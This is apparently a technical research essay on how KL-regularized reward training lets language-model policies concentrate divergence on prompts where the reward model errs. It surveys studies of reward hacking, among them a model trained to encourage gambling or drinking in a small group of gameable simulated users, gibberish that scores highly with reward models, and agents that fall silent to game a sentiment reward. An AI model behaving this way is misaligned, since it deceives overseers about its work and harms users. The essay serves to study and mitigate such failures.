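They also ran two experiments with artificial errors. In the first, they added a random error to each candidate's random true value and picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with the number of candidates. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it eventually fell in all six combinations tested, starting at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of them. In the second, they trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with the KL penalty adjusted towards a target KL of 0.5. A reward model supplied the true value, and the error depended on how many times the response contained the word "the". The proxy reward passed a billion, and the model filled its answers with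 "the". They caution that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would prevent it.

A policy doesn't need to concentrate its budget on particular prompts to exploit unlimited error, because any positive number of nats on a heavy-tailed prompt is enough. An even split gives each prompt κ nats, so the even and best splits can both exploit unlimited error whenever κ is above zero and the heavy-tailed group's share of prompts isn't zero.

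### The tail has to be heavy within a prompt

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends Theorem 1 to language models. They treat writing a response as a sequence of steps, where each step deterministically adds the chosen token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. They apply the construction to whole responses by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL over responses equals the KL over rewards. The new policy samples each token from this reweighted distribution, conditioned on the text so far.

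The last step of the proof computes the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities, without a factor for the probability of the prompt. That is correct when there is one fixed prompt, but the argument fails with many prompts. Reweighting by reward would usually change how common each prompt is, and no policy can do that.

The theorem needs a further condition, as an extreme case shows. Suppose every response to a given prompt gets the same reward, and these rewards are heavy-tailed across prompts. The reference policy's rewards are then heavy-tailed, as the theorem requires, but no policy can gain anything, because changing the response never changes the reward.

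In a less artificial case, errors are normal on every prompt, and the variance on each prompt is the reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Pooled over prompts, the errors follow exactly the Student's t-distribution in the last table. But the average variance is 1, so the best split reaches an average error of only 2.00 at 2 nats, and an even split reaches 1.60. The theorem does hold for each prompt separately, so what matters is whether a positive share of prompts have heavy-tailed errors of their own.

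Even with normal errors, the best split's gain can be unlimited if E[σ_x²] is infinite. For example, if the variance on each prompt is the reciprocal of an exponential variable with mean 1, the median error scale is 1.2 and the mean is 1.77, so an even split gains 3.54 at 2 nats. The best split's gain, √(2κ·E[σ_x²]), is infinite. This is entirely due to concentrating the budget on prompts with large error scales, because the gain on each prompt is finite at any finite number of nats.

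The growth is extremely slow, though. A policy that spends nats only on prompts with scales up to 10, which are 99% of all prompts, reaches an average of 4.0. Including scales up to 1,000 raises it to 7.3, and including scales up to a million raises it to 10.4. Only one prompt in a million has a scale above 1,000, and the best split up to that scale would need about 150,000 nats on its most extreme prompts. A real response is unlikely to use that much. In practice, this case behaves like normal errors with a large CV, whereas a policy can exploit heavy tails within a prompt with a small fraction of a nat.

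### Errors with a maximum

When errors have a maximum, a prompt's gain curve stops rising once the policy gives only the responses with the largest error. If these make up a fraction m of the reference's responses to the prompt, reaching that point takes ln(1/m) nats of KL. Zhang and colleagues prove the same threshold for the Rényi divergences, which include KL as a limiting case.

Suppose each prompt has a loophole that the reference uses once in 1,000 responses, and that the error on a given prompt is the same whenever the loophole appears. To keep the standard deviations at 1 and 10, the loophole's error has to be about 32 on an ordinary prompt and 316 on an error-prone one. The exploited error saturates once the policy always uses the loophole, which takes a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

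With κ = 2, the best split gives each error-prone prompt its 6.9 nats, which uses only 3.5% of the budget, and gives each ordinary prompt 1.95 nats. The policy then uses the loophole on essentially every error-prone prompt and about 38% of the time on ordinary ones. Under an even split, it would use the loophole 39% of the time on all prompts. The average exploited error is 15.0 under the best split and 13.3 under the even one. On the error-prone prompts, it is 316 under the best split and 122 under the even one.

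The advantage is larger when the budget only just covers the error-prone group. At 0.069 nats, the best split exploits more than three times as much error on average as the even one. Above 6.9 nats, both splits saturate every prompt, so they exploit the same amount of error.

Mroueh notes the common bound that a reward between −B and B can gain at most B√(2·KL). When the reward averages zero under the reference, its maximum already limits the gain to B, so the bound is no help beyond half a nat.

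Developers can impose a maximum by clipping the reward. Kwa and colleagues recommend light-tailed or bounded rewards where possible, and mention that training on Atari games commonly clips score changes to between −1 and 1. They add that clipping can also introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits gets no extra reward or penalty for gains or losses beyond the clipping limits.

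### All cases at 2 nats

The first three rows use the running example's scales, 10 on 1% of prompts and 1 on the rest. In the fourth row, the scales come from the distribution with infinite E[σ_x²], and the worst prompts are the 1% with the largest scales. The last row applies whenever the errors on the worst 1% are heavy-tailed.

| Errors on each prompt | Average, even split | Average, best split | Ratio | Worst 1%, even split | Worst 1%, best split |
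|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.18 | 2.82 | 1.29 | 20 | 142 |
| Exponential right tail | 3.8 | 20.6 | 5.4 | 35 | 2,048 |
| Loophole with a fixed error | 13.3 | 15.0 | 1.13 | 122 | 316 |
| Normal, with infinite E[σ_x²] | 3.54 | no limit | no limit | 40 | no limit |
| Heavy-tailed | no limit | no limit | undefined | no limit | no limit |

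## Does ordinary reward training concentrate KL in this way?

In theory it does, if one penalty coefficient applies to every prompt and the algorithm doesn't rescale the reward. But training raises the whole proxy reward, not just its error, so it uses more KL on prompts where the proxy's scores vary a lot, and that variation can come from true value as easily as from error. Some popular algorithms also rescale the reward on each prompt, which removes much of the effect. Experiments show that language models can learn to exploit a small group of prompts while behaving normally on the rest, but none of the studies discussed below reports the KL for each prompt.

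### Training follows the proxy, not the error

With a constant coefficient β, as Lambert derives, the best policy tilts the reference by exp(r/β) on every prompt, where r is the proxy reward. The earlier formula for prompt KL still holds if ψ_x now describes the proxy reward instead of the error, and expanding it for small λ gives

K_x ≈ (λ²/2) · (variance of the proxy reward on prompt x),

where the variance is over the reference policy's responses to x. For normal rewards this is exact at every λ.

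In the running example, where the true value has scale 1 and is independent of the error, the proxy's variance is 2 on an ordinary prompt and 101 on an error-prone one. The KL split that maximizes the proxy therefore uses 1.3 nats on each ordinary prompt and 68 on each error-prone one.

Suppose the two scales on the 1% group were swapped, so that true value has a scale of 10 there and error a scale of 1. These could be prompts where the reference's answers range from excellent to useless and the reward model distinguishes them well. The proxy's variance is still 101, so the policy still spends 68 nats on each of these prompts. But the average gain in true value rises from 1.16 to 2.30, and the exploited error falls from 2.30 to 1.16. The proxy reward and the KL are the same in both cases, so an uneven split of KL is not by itself evidence of exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight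 of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and prompt editing and reaches a similar conclusion, that a policy can move far in a direction where the evaluator stays accurate, or move slightly onto an exploit near its starting point.

It also matters whether the proxy tends to overrate bad answers. For normally distributed rewards, the gain in true value on a prompt is λ times the covariance between true value and proxy reward. On an error-prone prompt, where value has scale 1 and error has scale 10, that covariance is 1 + 10c, where c is the correlation between value and error, so it is negative when c is below −0.1. If c is −0.2 on the error-prone prompts and zero elsewhere, true value on those prompts falls by 1.16 instead of rising by 1.16, but the average gain over all prompts only drops from 1.16 to 1.14. On an ordinary prompt, where both scales are 1, true value rises unless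 the correlation is −1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw in their gold scores.

The variance formula can be badly wrong when large errors are rare. The reference uses the loophole from the last section once in 1,000 responses, and the loophole's error is 316. The error's variance is therefore 100, so at λ = 0.02 the formula predicts a KL of 0.02 nats. The exact KL is about 1.8 nats, and the policy uses the loophole 36% of the time. A developer who sampled a few of the reference's responses to that prompt would probably see no variance in the error.

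### What a KL controller does to the other prompts

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts β to keep the average KL near a target. In the rule Lambert gives, the controller computes the relative overshoot, (KL − target)/target, after each update, clips it to the range −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. So β can change by at most 2% per update, and it changes for all prompts at once.

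Suppose that every prompt is ordinary at first, with a proxy variance of 2, and the controller holds the average KL at 2 nats. β is then 0.71, and each prompt's true value rises by 1.41. Then suppose that 1% of the prompts have an error scale of 10, for example because developers add a new kind of prompt that the reward model has hardly seen. The table shows where the policy would settle if it reached the optimum.

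| Errors on the 1% group | Control of β | β | Nats, ordinary prompt | Nats, error-prone prompt | Average nats | Gain in true value, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | fixed | 0.71 | 2 | 101 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| Normal | controller, target 2 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 68 | 2 | 1.16 |
| Exponential right tail | fixed | 0.71 | 2 | no limit | no limit | 1.41 |
| Exponential right tail | controller, target 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 199 | 2 | 0.10 |

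Under a fixed β, the ordinary prompts are unaffected and the average KL rises, which a developer might notice. A controller brings the average back to 2 by raising β, which reduces the improvement on ordinary prompts. With exponential errors, they lose about 93% of it, because β must reach about 10 before the error-prone prompts stop absorbing KL. At 2% per update, this takes at least 134 updates, during which the penalty is too weak to stop the policy from optimizing for reward errors on the 1% group.

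Lambert notes that a controller makes experiments easier to compare, because runs with different random seeds end at the same KL. That KL is an average over prompts, so its distribution across prompts could still differ between runs.

The average KL over one batch would also be noisy in the normal case. About half of all 64-prompt batches contain no error-prone prompt, and their average KL is 1.3 nats. The average is 2.4 nats with one error-prone prompt and 3.4 with two. A controller that reacts to each batch would keep raising and lowering β. A KL curve that jumps between batches could therefore be a sign of concentration, though noise has many other causes in reinforcement learning.

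With the small constant β now in common use, training may never reach the optimum. Lambert gives 0.05 as the default in open-instruct, an open training codebase, and in the running example that value would put the optimum at 400 nats on an ordinary prompt. Under a simple model of training with no KL penalty, a run that stops early still concentrates KL. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is a step size, and then rescales. After T updates, the policy is the reference tilted by exp(ηTr). The tilt strength ηT is the same on every prompt, so K_x grows with the proxy's variance.

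### Algorithms that rescale the reward on each prompt

The conclusion changes for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. The version in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) draws eight responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Two prompts whose rewards differ only in scale, say by a factor of 10, therefore get the same normalized rewards.

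With large groups and an exactly computed KL penalty, GRPO's optimum on each prompt would be the reference tilted by exp(r/(βs_x)), where s_x is the standard deviation of the reward among the policy's own responses. Tilting a normal distribution doesn't change its standard deviation, so K_x is 1/(2β²) on every prompt, whatever the scale of its errors. In the running example this gives the even split, where an error-prone prompt gets 2 nats instead of 68 and its exploited error is 19.9 instead of 116.

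Rescaling has a drawback on prompts where all the responses are about equally good. Their rewards differ only slightly, perhaps only because of noise in the reward model, but GRPO divides these differences by their small standard deviation and spends as much KL on these prompts as on any others.

Rescaling also weakens the effect of extreme errors. In a group of eight, no response can be more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above the group's mean. When one response scores far above the other seven, making its error ten times larger barely changes the update. Kwa and colleagues construct policies that make a few responses ever more extreme, which would add little reward under GRPO. But rescaling does not remove differences in the shape of the errors, so a prompt with a rare loophole can still take up more KL than a prompt with normally distributed errors.

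### Shared weights

Both calculations let the policy change its responses to one prompt without changing its responses to any other. Razin, Wang and colleagues call such a policy tabular in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), because it has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes its responses to others.

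Razin and colleagues prove that such models need a minimum training time to raise the reward on any chosen prompt by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the proxy reward within a prompt, averaged over the training prompts, so dividing v by eight doubles the minimum time. The theorem is consistent with the idea that variation among the responses to a prompt drives training. In the running example, the error-prone prompts are 1% of prompts but supply a third of the average variance. But the theorem only limits how fast training can go. It does not determine which prompts change most, and a prompt with no variance of its own can still change because of training on the others.

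Shared weights would prevent this concentration if the model couldn't tell prompts where the reward is error-prone from ordinary ones, or couldn't learn to answer them differently. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do both.

### Exploiting 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that was already safety-trained, on ratings from simulated users. In their therapy setting, a user describes a harmful habit such as gambling, drinking or theft and asks for help. A second copy of the model then rates the reply from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective.

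Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The others rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

In each round, Williams and colleagues used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. When all users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% were gameable, it still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give appropriate advice to the other 98%. Williams and colleagues report that the effect showed little sign of weakening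 as the share of gameable users fell. At 2%, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

An arbitrary clue was enough for the model to separate the groups. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible profiles, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn a user's type only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

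This last result shows what happens when the model can't tell the prompts apart. Two users who send identical messages are a single prompt to the policy, so any exploitation also reaches the wrong users. The harmful behaviour also spread between topics within a setting, and often between settings, an effect of shared weights that the arithmetic doesn't include.

Williams and colleagues did not train under a KL budget, and they report their main results as ratings and rates of harmful behaviour rather than KL divergences. A rough calculation suggests that such a budget might constrain the behaviour very little. If the original model encouraged a gameable user's habit once in 1,000 replies, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats on those prompts. If 2% of prompts were affected, that would add 0.14 nats to the average, or 7% of a 2-nat budget.

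The experiment's selection method may have made targeting easier, because it compared conversations with different users instead of several replies to the same user. If the ranking covered all users together, the gameable 2% could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. The experimenters also simulated the users and decided in advance which ones would reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model with shared weights can target a rare group, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback contains such a group.

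Williams and colleagues also trained on other prompts by mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples in some runs. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, while the model's scores on the standard tests improved.

### Where the proxy gains appear

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether gains in proxy reward come from hacked responses. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model sees an image and a question and must decide whether to answer or refuse. The simplest reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusing. Another also matched keywords against a reference answer. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged which responses were reward hacking.

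They compared two rates. The reward hacking rate is the share of all responses that the judge classed as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counting only the inputs on which the trained model earned a higher proxy reward than the model before reinforcement learning. They report that, on unambiguous inputs, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the reward hacking rate for both rewards at both 2 and 32 billion parameters.

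This is the closest of these results to a direct test, and it supports the idea that gains concentrate where the reward is wrong. However, the rate counts inputs and ignores how much the reward rose on each one. It also doesn't require the original response to have been sound, so an input counts as newly rewarded even if the earlier model hacked it too and got a lower score. Yao and colleagues take the result as proof that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but this comparison alone can't establish that.

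The hacking rate also depended on the reward. With the structure-only reward, it was 42.6% for the smallest model and 18.3% for the largest. With keyword matching, it was 25.5% and 11.9%. Ambiguous inputs raised the smallest model's rate to 48.1% under the structure-only reward and to 30.6% under keyword matching. These increases fit the expectation that training exploits unclear cases more, but they are small compared with the hundredfold difference in exploited error between the two kinds of prompt in the running example.

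Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms under an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO, which judges each response against the average of the others. DAPO's rate was 67.2% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 45.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute GRPO's lower rate than RLOO's to its rescaling, which dilutes extreme rewards. Rescaling could well reduce exploitation, but the reward rule was the same for every input, so this comparison can't show whether GRPO also divides KL more evenly between prompts.

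### Spending a KL budget within one conversation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) did enforce a KL budget, and they found a different kind of concentration. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation, with Mixtral, an open language model, playing the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the reference policy.

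They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent that also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, and gave agents budgets of 10 or 20 nats.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence earns a steady reward. The agents used a large part of their KL budget in the first few replies to switch from ordinary conversation to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little KL. The 10-nat agents used nearly all of their budget on the same switch and managed it only some of the time. GPT-3.5, judging pairs of conversations, preferred the reference model's teaching to the 20-nat agents'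 in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%.

Making the conversation longer under the same budget lowers the KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

Every conversation had the same opening, so the agent could not shift KL between prompts, and the experiment shows concentration over tokens only. It does give an idea of how much KL a complete change of behaviour takes. If 20 nats are enough to change how a model answers a prompt, then a policy with an average budget of 2 nats could make such a change on 10% of prompts and match the reference on the rest.

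Cohen and colleagues also offer a reason why switches may add little KL on unusual prompts. Their theorem concerns an idealised reference policy that predicts human behaviour by weighing every computable explanation of it. In a situation that has never come up before, this predictor gives a small but real probability to the human starting to behave in some simple new way, because it has no data that would rule this out. A policy can then earn nearly the maximum reward while its KL stays below a bound that depends on how briefly one can describe the new situation, the reward and the level of reward to reach. The bound rises with more training data, because the situations that are still new take longer to describe, but it rises extremely slowly. No real model is such a predictor, and the experiment did not test every step of the argument. If the argument carries over to real models, a change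 in behaviour adds less KL on unfamiliar prompts, where the reward model probably also makes larger errors.

### How large the errors are in real reward models

Whether the policy would spend 68 nats or thousands on a prompt depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed at the extremes. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written after five random starting tokens. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues conclude that these models' errors are probably light-tailed.

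Their measurement covers the reward, not its error, though a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. It also pools responses to thousands of starting texts, and as the earlier examples showed, pooling can hide a heavy tail on a few prompts. With 16,000 samples, it can probe the tail only to about 9.7 nats, far short of 68.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher-scoring sequences.

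The gibberish study by Zhang and colleagues found much larger errors in a different reward model, one that ranked first on a public benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to search for text that humans would recognise as meaningless but the reward model would score highly. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers scored +17.5 on average, while gibberish from the two best attacks averaged +33.6 and +43.8. In the stronger attack, all 800 responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so random sampling, which Kwa and colleagues used, can miss very large errors that training would find.

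They trained with no KL penalty and reported scores but not divergences, so it isn't clear how much KL these errors would use under a budget. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found uses about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a gibberish answer of 2,048 tokens would use about 20,000 nats, and an average budget of 2 nats would allow it on only one prompt in 10,000. But the gibberish is highly repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict, so the real KL could be far lower, much as continued silence added little KL in Cohen and colleagues' conversations.

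The study also gives little information about how errors differ between prompts, because it averages the scores over the 100 prompts and the attack worked on almost all of them. If the policy can reach errors of this size on every prompt at a similar KL, there is no advantage in favouring particular prompts, and the exploited error would be large however the KL is split between them.

### What a direct measurement would need

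None of these studies reports how K_x or the error scale σ_x is distributed over prompts after reward training. Lambert cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that the average KL on a new task's data predicts how much of its earlier skills a model forgets, with an R² of 0.96. The average KL is therefore a good guide to an average outcome, but it doesn't show on which prompts the model's behavior changed.

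Measuring K_x should take little extra compute. When developers compute KL during training, they already sum the difference between the two models' log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, then average over the batch. They would only need to keep the sum for each response. For normally distributed rewards, this sum has a mean of K_x and a standard deviation of √(2K_x) over the policy's own responses. In the running example, it would be 68 ± 12 on an error-prone prompt and 1.3 ± 1.6 on an ordinary one. With one response to each of 10,000 prompts, about 100 of the sums would be far larger than the rest.

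As the swapped example showed, separating error from true value requires a better judge than the proxy. The experiments of Gao and colleagues have one in their gold reward model, which can score any response that the proxy scores. With eight reference responses per prompt, the estimate of σ_x would typically be off by about a quarter, which is accurate enough to distinguish a scale of 1 from a scale of 10. Plotting K_x against σ_x would show whether KL is concentrated on the prompts where the proxy is most wrong.

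## Does a separate KL limit for each prompt fix it?

A separate KL limit for each prompt removes most of the advantage of concentrating KL, as long as the errors do not have heavy tails. In the running example, adding a cap of 5 nats per prompt to the 2-nat average lowers the highest possible average exploited error from 2.82 to 2.28 with normal errors, and from 20.6 to 4.1 with exponential ones. Splitting the KL evenly across prompts gives 2.18 and 3.8, so concentrating it gains little under the cap. But the cap also blocks real improvements that need a large divergence, is hard to enforce on prompts that training rarely samples, and still leaves far more exploited error on error-prone prompts than on ordinary ones. With heavy-tailed errors, the cap puts no limit on the exploited error.

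### The best split under a cap

The theorem by Vuong and colleagues that gives the shared tilt also covers a cap on each state, and it carries over to prompts. Suppose the policy must keep the average KL at or below κ and the KL on every prompt at or below c. The best policy tilts every prompt with one shared strength λ, except where that tilt would use more than c nats. On those prompts it uses a weaker tilt that spends exactly c. So

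k_x = min( c, K_x(λ) ),

where K_x(λ) is the prompt KL of the shared tilt, and λ rises until the average reaches κ.

In the running example with normal errors, a 5-nat cap removes almost all of the 100.5 nats that the best uncapped split puts on each error-prone prompt. The shared tilt strength on ordinary prompts then rises to 1.98 and they use 1.97 nats each, while error-prone prompts get a tilt strength of only 0.32. The table shows the exploited error for several caps, all at an average budget of 2 nats.

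| Cap per prompt | Average, normal errors | Worst 1%, normal errors | Average, exponential errors | Worst 1%, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats (even split) | 2.18 | 20 | 3.8 | 35 |
| 5 nats | 2.28 | 32 | 4.1 | 71 |
| 20 nats | 2.52 | 63 | 5.6 | 232 |
| None | 2.82 | 142 | 20.6 | 2,048 |

A per-prompt cap equal to the average budget forces the policy to split the budget evenly across prompts, and a lower cap makes the average limit irrelevant. The cap matters much more with exponential errors, because without it the policy would use nearly the whole budget on the error-prone prompts.

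The results are similar when the policy trains on the proxy reward instead of the error alone. With normal errors and true value of scale 1 on every prompt, the 5-nat cap raises the average gain in true value from 1.16 to 1.39, compared with 1.40 for the even split. It also lowers the average exploited error from 2.30 to 1.70.

A cap on each prompt's KL also keeps a KL controller from raising β so far that ordinary prompts gain little. With exponential errors on the 1% group and a 2-nat target, a 5-nat cap limits the error-prone prompts' contribution to the average KL to 0.05 nats. β then settles at about 0.71 instead of 10, and the gain in true value on an ordinary prompt is 1.40 instead of 0.10.

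### Why trust-region methods gave up the per-state limit

Reinforcement learning researchers wanted a separate KL limit for each state before anyone trained language models this way. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced a method that improves a policy in small steps, choosing each one by estimating the new policy's performance from data that the old policy collected. The estimate ignores that the new policy will visit different states. They proved that the true performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, so an update that maximises this lower bound can't make the policy worse.

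That is a reason to limit the KL in every state. Schulman and colleagues formulated the problem this way but found it impractical "due to the large number of constraints", so they limited the average KL instead, which they called a heuristic. The per-state limit was tractable only on cart-pole, a small task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. It learned somewhat more slowly there than the average limit, and they concluded that the two have similar effects. This is weak evidence about prompts whose reward errors differ by a factor of ten, because it comes from one small task with a correct reward.

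The theoretical reason for TRPO's per-state limit doesn't apply to prompts. The constant in its bound is proportional to the discount factor, the weight on future rewards. If we treat a whole response as one action, no later state depends on it, so the constant is zero. Since the prompt distribution is fixed, TRPO's estimate of the new policy's expected reward is exact. The reason to cap each prompt's KL is that the reward can be wrong, which TRPO's theory doesn't cover.

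TRPO's limit also applies to a different quantity, the divergence of the previous policy from the new one. The limit was 0.01 in the robot experiments, but a policy could take many such steps and end up far from where it started.

Later theory partly justified using the average KL. Li, Clavette and He (2021), in *An Analytical Update Rule for General Policy Optimization*, point out that the largest KL can be very large even when two policies agree in most states. They prove a guarantee that uses the average KL, and they describe it as tighter than TRPO's. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its constant is about 2,500 times TRPO's, so it is tighter only if the largest KL is more than about 2,500 times the average. In the running example, the best split has a largest KL of only about 50 times the average. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so it does not rule out a policy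 that does badly in a few states.

Vuong and colleagues approximated the per-state limit with little computation. During an update, they ignore any sampled state whose KL has passed the limit, a rule they call per-state acceptance. On ten simulated robot tasks, their method finished 27% ahead of TRPO on average. Without per-state acceptance, the lead fell to 9%, even after they retuned the other settings. Removing the rule that stops an update once the average KL reaches its target only reduced the lead to 24%. The robots trained on the tasks' own rewards, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the reward is wrong. They are evidence that separate limits can make learning more efficient, at least for small networks.

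### What a cap costs

A per-prompt cap applies equally whether the policy is exploiting errors on a prompt or learning something useful. In the swapped version of the running example, where the large variation on the 1% group is in true value, the 5-nat cap lowers the average gain in true value from 2.30 to 1.70. It also raises the average exploited error from 1.16 to 1.39, because it shifts KL budget from prompts where the proxy is reliable to prompts where half of the proxy's variation is error.

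A separate KL limit for each prompt also restricts how often the policy can give correct answers that are rare under the reference. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Solving it every time takes 6.9 nats, the same as the loophole, so a policy with a 5-nat cap can solve it at most 80% of the time. If the reference solves it once in a million attempts, the cap allows 41%. The same 5-nat cap still lets the policy use the loophole in 80% of its responses to an error-prone prompt, which reduces the exploited error from 316 to 252.

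Recent work on reasoning models found a similar drawback when rewards are reliable. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, trained small models on maths and coding problems, where a program checks the answers. Common algorithms for this stop reinforcing a response once its probability has risen by a fixed proportion since the data was collected. Jia and colleagues drew eight responses to each problem and counted the correct ones. When only one was correct, its probability tended to rise fastest, yet the fixed limit stopped the reinforcement of such responses about as often as that of correct answers to easy problems.

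Their method sets a looser limit when correct answers are rare. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the limit on the average change per token is 0.3% when all eight responses are correct and rises to 0.5% when only one is. On six maths benchmarks, this model answered 37.9% of questions correctly on average, against 36.8% with a limit of 0.3% for every prompt and 37.7% with a limit of 0.5% for every prompt. Its accuracy was higher than with the 0.5% limit on AIME 2024, a hard competition (17.9% against 16.2%), but lower on the easier AMC problems (53.4% against 55.3%).

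These differences are small, and the limit applies to each update, not to the total distance from the reference. They are still in the direction we'd expect if hard problems need more divergence than easy ones. But the rule loosens the limit for responses that score far above the others in their group. With a verifier, these are rare correct answers, but with a learned reward model, some would be responses that the model badly overrates.

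A separate limit for each prompt is also hard to enforce. Vuong and colleagues could only check states that appeared in their samples. Similarly, for a language model, we would have to estimate K_x from a few responses to each training prompt. With normal rewards, if a prompt's KL is 5 nats, the log-ratio is 5 ± 3.2 for one response and 5 ± 1.1 averaged over eight. An average over eight responses is precise enough to catch a prompt at 68 nats, but not to hold a prompt at exactly 5. A policy that rarely uses an extreme exploit is harder to catch, because most samples would show no change from the reference.

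A prompt with a frequency of one in 100,000 may never appear in training, but the policy's responses to it can still change because the same weights are used for every prompt. Even for sampled prompts, per-state acceptance doesn't strictly cap the KL. Once the policy passes the limit in a state, both the reward term and the KL term are dropped for that state, so nothing pulls the policy back, and updates for other states can push it further past the limit. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Otto and colleagues that moves the policy in each state back inside the limit exactly, but it doesn't work for language models because it requires a policy that chooses actions from a normal distribution.

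### Equal KL is not equal error

Suppose a cap worked perfectly and every prompt had the same KL. With normal errors, the exploited error would still be ten times larger on error-prone prompts, because it is σ_x√(2k). To make the exploited error equal to some level E on every prompt, the nats have to follow

k_x = E² / (2σ_x²).

This split gives each prompt nats in inverse proportion to σ_x², the reverse of the split that best exploits error. With an average of 2 nats in the running example, each ordinary prompt gets 2.02 nats and each error-prone prompt gets 0.02. The exploited error is then 2.01 on every prompt, whereas under an even split it averages 2.18 and reaches 20 on the error-prone prompts.

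The equal-error split allows little KL on the error-prone prompts. If the policy trains on the proxy, true value on those prompts rises by only about 0.02, compared with 0.20 under the even split. Giving up that gain seems reasonable if errors tend to fall on bad responses, and a small loss if they don't.

Setting these limits requires knowing σ_x. If the estimate is a quarter too low, the exploited error on that prompt is a third higher than intended, which is tolerable. But estimating σ_x requires a judge better than the proxy, because using the spread of the proxy's own scores would also reduce KL on prompts where the responses really do differ in quality.

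### Methods that limit every prompt by construction

Best-of-n sampling limits the KL on every prompt without measuring it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL from the reference is at most ln n − (n−1)/n on each prompt, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Many earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. The paper gives a counterexample in which the reference model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n sampling from that model has a KL of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula keeps growing with n.

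The formula is nearly exact when each response is improbable, as with long answers. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore treat the KL as the same constant on every prompt. The KL is actually lower on prompts with only a few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions.

The limit doesn't depend on how the method chooses among the n candidates. If the reference produces a response from a given set with probability a, the method can return a response from that set only if at least one candidate falls in it, which has probability 1 − (1−a)ⁿ (at most na). Choosing the highest-scoring candidate reaches the probability 1 − (1−a)ⁿ when the set consists of the top-scoring responses, so no other way of picking one of the n candidates has a larger KL than the formula allows.

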